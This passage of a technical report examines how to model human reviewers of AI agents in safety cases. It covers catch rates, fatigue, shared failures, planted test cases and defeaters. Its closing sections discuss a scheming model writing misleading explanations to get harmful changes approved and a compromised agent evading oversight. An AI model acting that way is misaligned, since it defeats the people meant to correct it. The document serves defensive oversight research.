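| Basic error rates and dependence formulas | Mainly expert judgement, with some simulator evidence |
| 90% and 99% of drivers | Conventional thresholds, which tests can partly check |
| Four seconds to respond to MCAS | Convention, which a simulator session contradicted |
| 5 seconds and 0.25 g for a resolution advisory | Working assumption, since compared with radar and onboard recordings |

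Hardly any of these figures were originally measured in the people they describe. The chemical industry's figure of one failure in ten when people have 10 minutes to act matches Swain and Guttmann's estimate for diagnosis, but both rest largely on judgement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The rules are more alike in their conditions than in their numbers. They give credit for a human response only if the person has enough time, can pick out the signal from everything else that is happening, and has practised the action. The signal must also still work after the failure that makes the action necessary, which it did not at Buncefield. Process and nuclear engineers also cap the credit, however well trained the person is, to allow for anything the engineers have failed to think of.

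A conventional number can be reasonable without data if it errs on the safe side. If operators actually miss one alarm in 50, a plant that assumed they miss one in ten may have bought a shut-off valve it didn't need. Boeing's assumption erred on the unsafe side, and the aircraft flew with a single sensor where a more cautious rating would have required at least two.

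## How should a realistic human response model enter an AI safety case?

Other industries mostly use convention to decide how much credit to give a human response. A developer that relies on people to stop an AI agent's harmful actions can instead measure how its own reviewers respond and use the result in the safety case. An example with invented numbers shows how far the measured response can be from the ideal one.

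Suppose an agent attempts 10 harmful actions. An ideal reviewer stops 99% of them, so on average only 0.1 gets through. A more realistic reviewer looks at half of the actions, recognises 60% of the harmful ones they see, and acts in time in 80% of those cases. The share they stop is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24.

This reviewer stops 2.4 of the 10 harmful actions, and 7.6 get through. A second reviewer with the same abilities helps only if the two fail on different cases:

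| Reviewers (illustrative) | Harmful actions stopped | Get through, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One ideal reviewer | 99% | 0.1 |
| One realistic reviewer | 24% | 7.6 |
| Two realistic reviewers who fail independently | 42% | 5.8 |
| Two realistic reviewers who fail on the same cases | 24% | 7.6 |

By the same calculation, the single reviewer would improve most by looking at every action, which would raise the share of harmful actions they stop from 24% to 48%. Perfect recognition would raise it to only 40%, and perfect timing to 30%. But if looking at twice as many actions cut the reviewer's recognition of harmful ones from 60% to 30%, they would still stop only 24%.

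### State what the person has to do

The claim that "people review the agent's work" is too vague to test. A testable claim is that a reviewer reads every change the agent makes to the company's deployment system before it takes effect, has the authority to block it, and blocks it if it is harmful. The relevant success rate is the percentage of harmful changes that people stop, with unreviewed changes included in the total. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a count of completed reviews does not measure.

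The safety claim has to cover the software that decides what people see. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Automatic filters narrow down the flagged transcripts first, so the chance that a person reads a truly harmful one depends almost entirely on how well the filters work. That chance may be much higher than the 1 in 2,000 that random selection would give. Testing only how well people judge the 50 transcripts they receive would leave out the step at which most harmful ones could be lost.

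### Describe a range of responses

A pilot model needs to cover whether the pilot responds, when, how strongly and in which direction. The same four parts apply to someone who reviews a coding agent:

| Part of the model | Pilot | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Follows the advisory or ignores it | Acts on a harmful change or lets it through |
| Delay | Seconds before the aircraft starts to manoeuvre | Minutes or hours before the agent stops |
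| Strength | Acceleration and vertical speed | Leaves a comment, blocks the change or suspends the agent |
| Direction | Climbs or descends | Blocks a harmful change, or overrules a filter that had correctly blocked it |

Stroeve varies whether, when and how strongly the pilot responds, but a pilot who responds always flies in the advised direction. The delay before a first advisory takes effect is a fixed 2.5 seconds of preparation plus a variable time that averages another 2.5 seconds. The variable time follows a lognormal distribution, so it is never negative but is occasionally very long.

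A reviewer's chance of acting in time depends on how quickly the harm becomes irreversible, as well as on the reviewer. Suppose that half of all interventions come within 5 minutes, 80% within 30 minutes and 95% within 4 hours. The reviewer in the example then stops 15% of harmful actions if the damage becomes irreversible after 5 minutes, 24% if it does so after 30 minutes, and about 29% if it does so after 4 hours. An average delay would not be enough to calculate these figures.

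Weak responses reduce the protection further. If a third of the reviewer's interventions prevent only half of the harm, because they undo one of two damaging changes, the protection falls from 24% to 20%.

### Let the response depend on the situation

Catch rates can vary greatly between tasks, even within one experiment. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%, but the rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

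The share of defects fixed also rose with self-rated skill, from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Seeing the agent fail may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group contained just six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

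A safety case should use separate rates for different kinds of change and weight them by the harm each kind could do, because an average can hide a weak response where the danger is greatest. Each added condition leaves less data for each rate, so a sensible start would be a few conditions that the developer can observe before a review begins, such as the type of change, the reviewer's skill and how many reviews they have done that day.

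Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the last of these. The reviewer's reliability after n reviews is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, reliability is still 100% after 25 reviews, falls to 60% after 45 and reaches its minimum of 20% after 65. Turan applied this to 125 actions that an automatic guard either allowed or sent to the reviewer. When the guard sent everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent about 64% of the actions, starting with those it rated riskiest, only 42% did.

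More review can therefore reduce safety, but this result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not measure in people. In Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, people refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. This supports the assumed decline in reliability, but not the assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfectly reliable.

### Work out who fails together

Two people can miss the same things without ever speaking to each other, simply because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all harmful changes are as hard as the hardest task in the programming study and half are as easy as the easiest. One reviewer then misses 58.5% on average. Squaring that figure suggests that two reviewers would both miss 34%. The correct calculation treats the two kinds separately:

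½ × 0.92² + ½ × 0.25² = 45%.

Reviewers who talk to each other, or who assume that a colleague has already checked, would do worse still. A developer with no data on this can use the dependence formulas from nuclear engineering as a stopgap. In the opening example, 5.8 of the 10 harmful actions get through if the reviewers are independent. The formulas predict that this would rise to 6.0 with moderate dependence and 6.7 with high dependence.

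Planting errors can directly reveal which ones reviewers all miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. For all seven that none of them found, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, so some reviewers may have found more errors by objecting to more of the text. People may also miss different things than AI reviewers do. A developer could still plant errors to find out what its people and monitors all miss, since adding more of the same reviewers would not help with those cases.

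Failures shared by a person and an AI monitor matter most when the person is supposed to catch what the monitor misses. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused dangerous commands about a third as often when the automatic check had missed them. The safety case should therefore use the person's success rate on the cases the monitor misses, which may be much lower than their overall rate. If the person reads a summary written by the monitor, their review will also miss anything the summary leaves out.

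A failed review can also remove another safeguard. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system for checking payments in a US food assistance programme. Cases that the AI flags go to a reviewer and then skip the ordinary checks, while unflagged cases can still receive them. A reviewer who fails to correct a flagged error therefore does more damage than an AI that fails to flag it.

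### Try the argument with less credit

The next step is to repeat the safety calculation with no credit for the reviewer, with the measured credit and with ideal credit. Suppose the developer can tolerate two of the 10 harmful actions. It considers relying on the reviewer alone or adding an automatic filter that blocks 90% of harmful actions first:

| Credit for the reviewer (illustrative) | Get through with the reviewer alone | Get through with the filter added |
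|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| Measured, 24% | 7.6 | 0.76 |
| Ideal, 99% | 0.1 | 0.01 |

With the reviewer alone, the system meets the limit only if the reviewer is close to ideal, and the measurements contradict that. Adding the filter keeps the system within the limit even if the reviewer does nothing, so uncertainty about the reviewer no longer affects the decision. The evidence for the filter therefore has to be strong. The 0.76 figure is probably optimistic, because the actions that get past the filter may be harder to recognise.

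A developer can also work backwards to find the lowest success rate at which the argument still holds. Without a filter, the reviewer must stop at least 80% of the 10 actions to let through no more than two. A reviewer who looks at only half of the actions cannot reach that rate, however skilled.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, apply this idea to AI agents that audit patients' records, for example to find out whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. If the agent is confident enough, the system accepts its answer. Otherwise the case goes to a person. The share of cases with a correct result is

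R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share accepted without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases and h is the share of reviewed cases that people get right.

Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, assumed that h was 90% instead of measuring it. Their target was to show with 95% confidence that at least 76% of results were correct. With Claude Sonnet 5, which sent 30% of cases to people, the system met the target as long as people got at least 68% of those cases right. With GPT-5.6-Luna, people had to get at least 89% right. Both systems meet the target at the assumed 90%, but the one with GPT-5.6-Luna would miss it if people did slightly worse.

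Chatrath and colleagues also varied h, the assumed accuracy of the human reviewers. With h at 80%, the procedure sent every case to a person in 311 of 496 combinations of system and target. The method therefore shows how much depends on the reviewers. But it uses the same h for every reviewed case, although, as they acknowledge, the cases an agent is unsure about may also be harder for people. A target of 76% correct results is also far too loose for rare, severe harm, for which they suggest adding a separate limit on the worst losses.

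### Measure the reviewers

Planted test cases measure recognition most directly, because the developer knows the right answer. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend putting invented failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses among the requests that people approve. For past cases without a known answer, they suggest having people judge them with plenty of time and comparing those judgements with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

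The test should cover the whole chain, so planted cases should enter where the agent's real actions do. If the developer puts them directly on a reviewer's screen, the result won't account for any cases the monitors would have failed to pass on. The planted cases must also cause no damage if someone approves them.

Suppose a developer plants 100 harmful changes and its reviewers stop 24. Given sampling error alone, the true rate at which they stop harmful changes could be from about 17% to 33%. A cautious safety case would use 17%, and so assume that 83 of every 100 harmful actions get through rather than 76.

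Several biases are harder to calculate:

- **People may notice the test.** Each planted case that reviewers discover can make them more careful for a while, as visible failures seem to have done in the programming study.
- **Feedback can change performance.** In the same study, people fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Practice may explain some of the rise. The first figure is the better guide to reviewers who never learn what they missed.
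- **The number of planted cases can matter.** *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that could look up figures to check a financial document. When told that 3% of documents contained errors instead of the true 30%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per document. The experiment did not test people, but reviewers who expect frequent test cases might also check more than they otherwise would.
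- **People may disagree about the right answer.** Turan had an AI model label 125 agent actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The most relaxed one called 87 actions safe, and a cautious one only 45. Planting only obvious cases avoids the disagreement but probably overstates how well reviewers handle subtle ones.

Logs cover every real decision and don't alert anyone to a test. They can show which actions people opened, how long they spent on them and how soon they intervened. Reid and colleagues would also track how long requests wait, how many each person approves per hour and how often people overrule the system. But logs cannot show how many harmful actions people approved unless someone later discovers the harm.

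Time spent is at best a rough guide to attention. Participants in the programming study spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent checking. Their confidence was an even poorer guide. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate good reviews from bad ones either.

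Simulator-style trials are better suited to studying delays and rare emergencies. An operator might sit at a copy of their normal workstation while a simulated agent starts deleting backups and other alerts compete for attention. Stroeve points out that the results of such trials with pilots depend on who takes part, their experience and their instructions. People who know they are in a trial may try harder than usual, or take it less seriously because nothing real is at stake, so the developer cannot assume that trials only ever overstate how well reviewers perform.

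None of these methods provides much direct evidence about the worst events. If reviewers stop all 100 planted cases, their true failure rate could still be about 3%, which is high if one failure would be catastrophic. The tests also include only dangers that someone thought of. Replays of near misses help a little because they come from real events, but anyone making an argument about severe harm still has to explain why people would respond to severe cases as they did to milder ones.

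### Write down what would refute the claim

Safety engineers call a doubt that could overturn a step in a safety case a defeater. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues recommend searching every step for defeaters. They also want the case to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. An entry for the reviewers in the example might look like this:

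| Part | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Reviewers stop at least 17% of harmful changes to the deployment system before they take effect |
| Conditions | One named version of the agent; trained reviewers; no more than 40 changes per person per day |
| Evidence | Reviewers stopped 24 of 100 planted changes under normal workload; logs show the delays |
| Argument | The planted changes are similar to the harmful ones the agent could make, and the claim uses the low end of the measured range |
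| Possible refutations | Reviewers recognised the tests; real harmful changes are subtler; the agent's own summaries mislead reviewers |
| Credit | 17% for one reviewer and none for a second, because nobody has measured whether they fail on the same cases |
| Withdraw the claim if | The agent changes version, the workload exceeds the limit, or reviewers stop fewer than 6 of 50 planted changes in a quarter |

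The developer should answer the refutations before claiming credit in the safety case. For example, it could ask reviewers afterwards which changes they thought were tests, and plant some changes that specialists had tried to make look harmless. If an important doubt remains, it should assume a lower rate or none.

If reviewers still stop 24% of planted changes on average, they will stop fewer than 6 of 50, the threshold for withdrawal, only about once in 100 quarters. But if the rate falls to 10%, one quarter's test has only about a 62% chance of revealing it. The developer could improve that chance by planting more changes, which takes more work, or by raising the threshold, which causes more false alarms.

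Withdrawing the claim means repeating the safety calculation without counting the reviewers as a safeguard. If the result is no longer acceptable, the developer has to restrict the agent until another safeguard or new evidence is available. The developer can respond to some problems earlier. For example, when reviewers have more work than they can handle, Reid and colleagues suggest slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers.

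### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Barrett and colleagues used categories such as "moderate" and "weak" to describe how strongly DeepMind's tests supported its claims, and did not publish numerical estimates. Such estimates would have been highly subjective, and the tests overlapped. The main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results applied to real use.

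Part of this objection applies to reviewers too. A catch rate is less subjective because it comes from counting, but a precise rate from unrealistic tests can still be wrong. A larger sample would narrow the 17%–33% range, but it would not make the planted changes more realistic.

But even without stating a percentage, a developer that argues that ordinary review prevents severe harm is relying on reviewers to stop nearly all of it. Even a rough number can show whether that claim holds. In the example, a catch rate anywhere from 17% to 33% lets through between 8.3 and 6.7 of the 10 harmful actions, far above the limit of two. If the plausible range had included results on both sides of the limit, the evidence would have been too weak to support the claim.

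### What if people change as the AI improves?

As an agent makes fewer mistakes, reviewers have less reason to check it carefully. Suppose an agent attempts 10 harmful actions and its reviewers stop 90% of them, so one gets through. A better version attempts only four, but the reviewers trust it more and stop only half, so two get through, twice as many as before. A safety case that still used the 90% rate would predict an average of only 0.4 harmful actions getting through.

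This is a strong reason to apply a measured rate to only one version of the agent and to measure again after each change. People's habits can also change while the agent stays the same, so regular planted cases are necessary. Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, which would help them keep the skills they need for review.

Optimisation can cause a similar problem. Aviation studies traditionally simulated encounters without altimeter errors and added the errors to the results afterwards. When Stroeve put the errors into the simulation itself, the estimated probability of a near miss in encounters with turns rose by 6% for TCAS II and by 63%, from a very low level, for ACAS Xa. He thinks this may be because ACAS Xa's developers had tuned it using the simpler method. He recommends that authorities validate a system with methods sufficiently independent of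 those used to design it. Likewise, a developer that trains an agent or monitor on a model of its reviewers should keep separate test cases, and preferably separate testers, for the safety case.

### What if the AI can influence its reviewer?

TCAS II cannot work out which advisory would persuade a particular pilot, but an AI agent can write explanations for the person reviewing its work, and a scheming model might choose them to get a harmful change approved. Past data on how people respond would then be a poor guide to reviewers' decisions, because it comes from cases where the agent was not trying to mislead anyone.

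*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as something an attacker could target. It examines threats to four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from earlier research: the overseer has to understand the system and the effects of intervening, be able to intervene, remain in control of their own actions, and have suitable motives. Most of the attackers it considers are people, but it notes that a powerful AI agent that has been compromised might itself try to evade oversight.

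In the model by Ditz and colleagues, overseers receive operating data from the AI system they oversee. A misleading report could therefore distort their understanding even if they keep the authority to intervene. A developer can reduce this risk by giving reviewers records that the AI system cannot alter, such as the actual changes to files, and by not letting it choose its reviewer. The developer can also have specialists write harmful changes with persuasive explanations and measure how many the reviewers approve.

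Such tests can show that reviewers are easy to mislead, but not that a more capable model would fail to mislead them. The third objection is therefore much harder to answer than the other two. A catch rate measured with ordinary errors can support a claim only about ordinary errors. If the safety case concerns a model that may be scheming, and reviewers depend on that model for their information, the developer should assume that the reviewers catch none of its harmful actions. In the example, the developer would then count all 10 harmful actions as getting through unless another safeguard stopped them.
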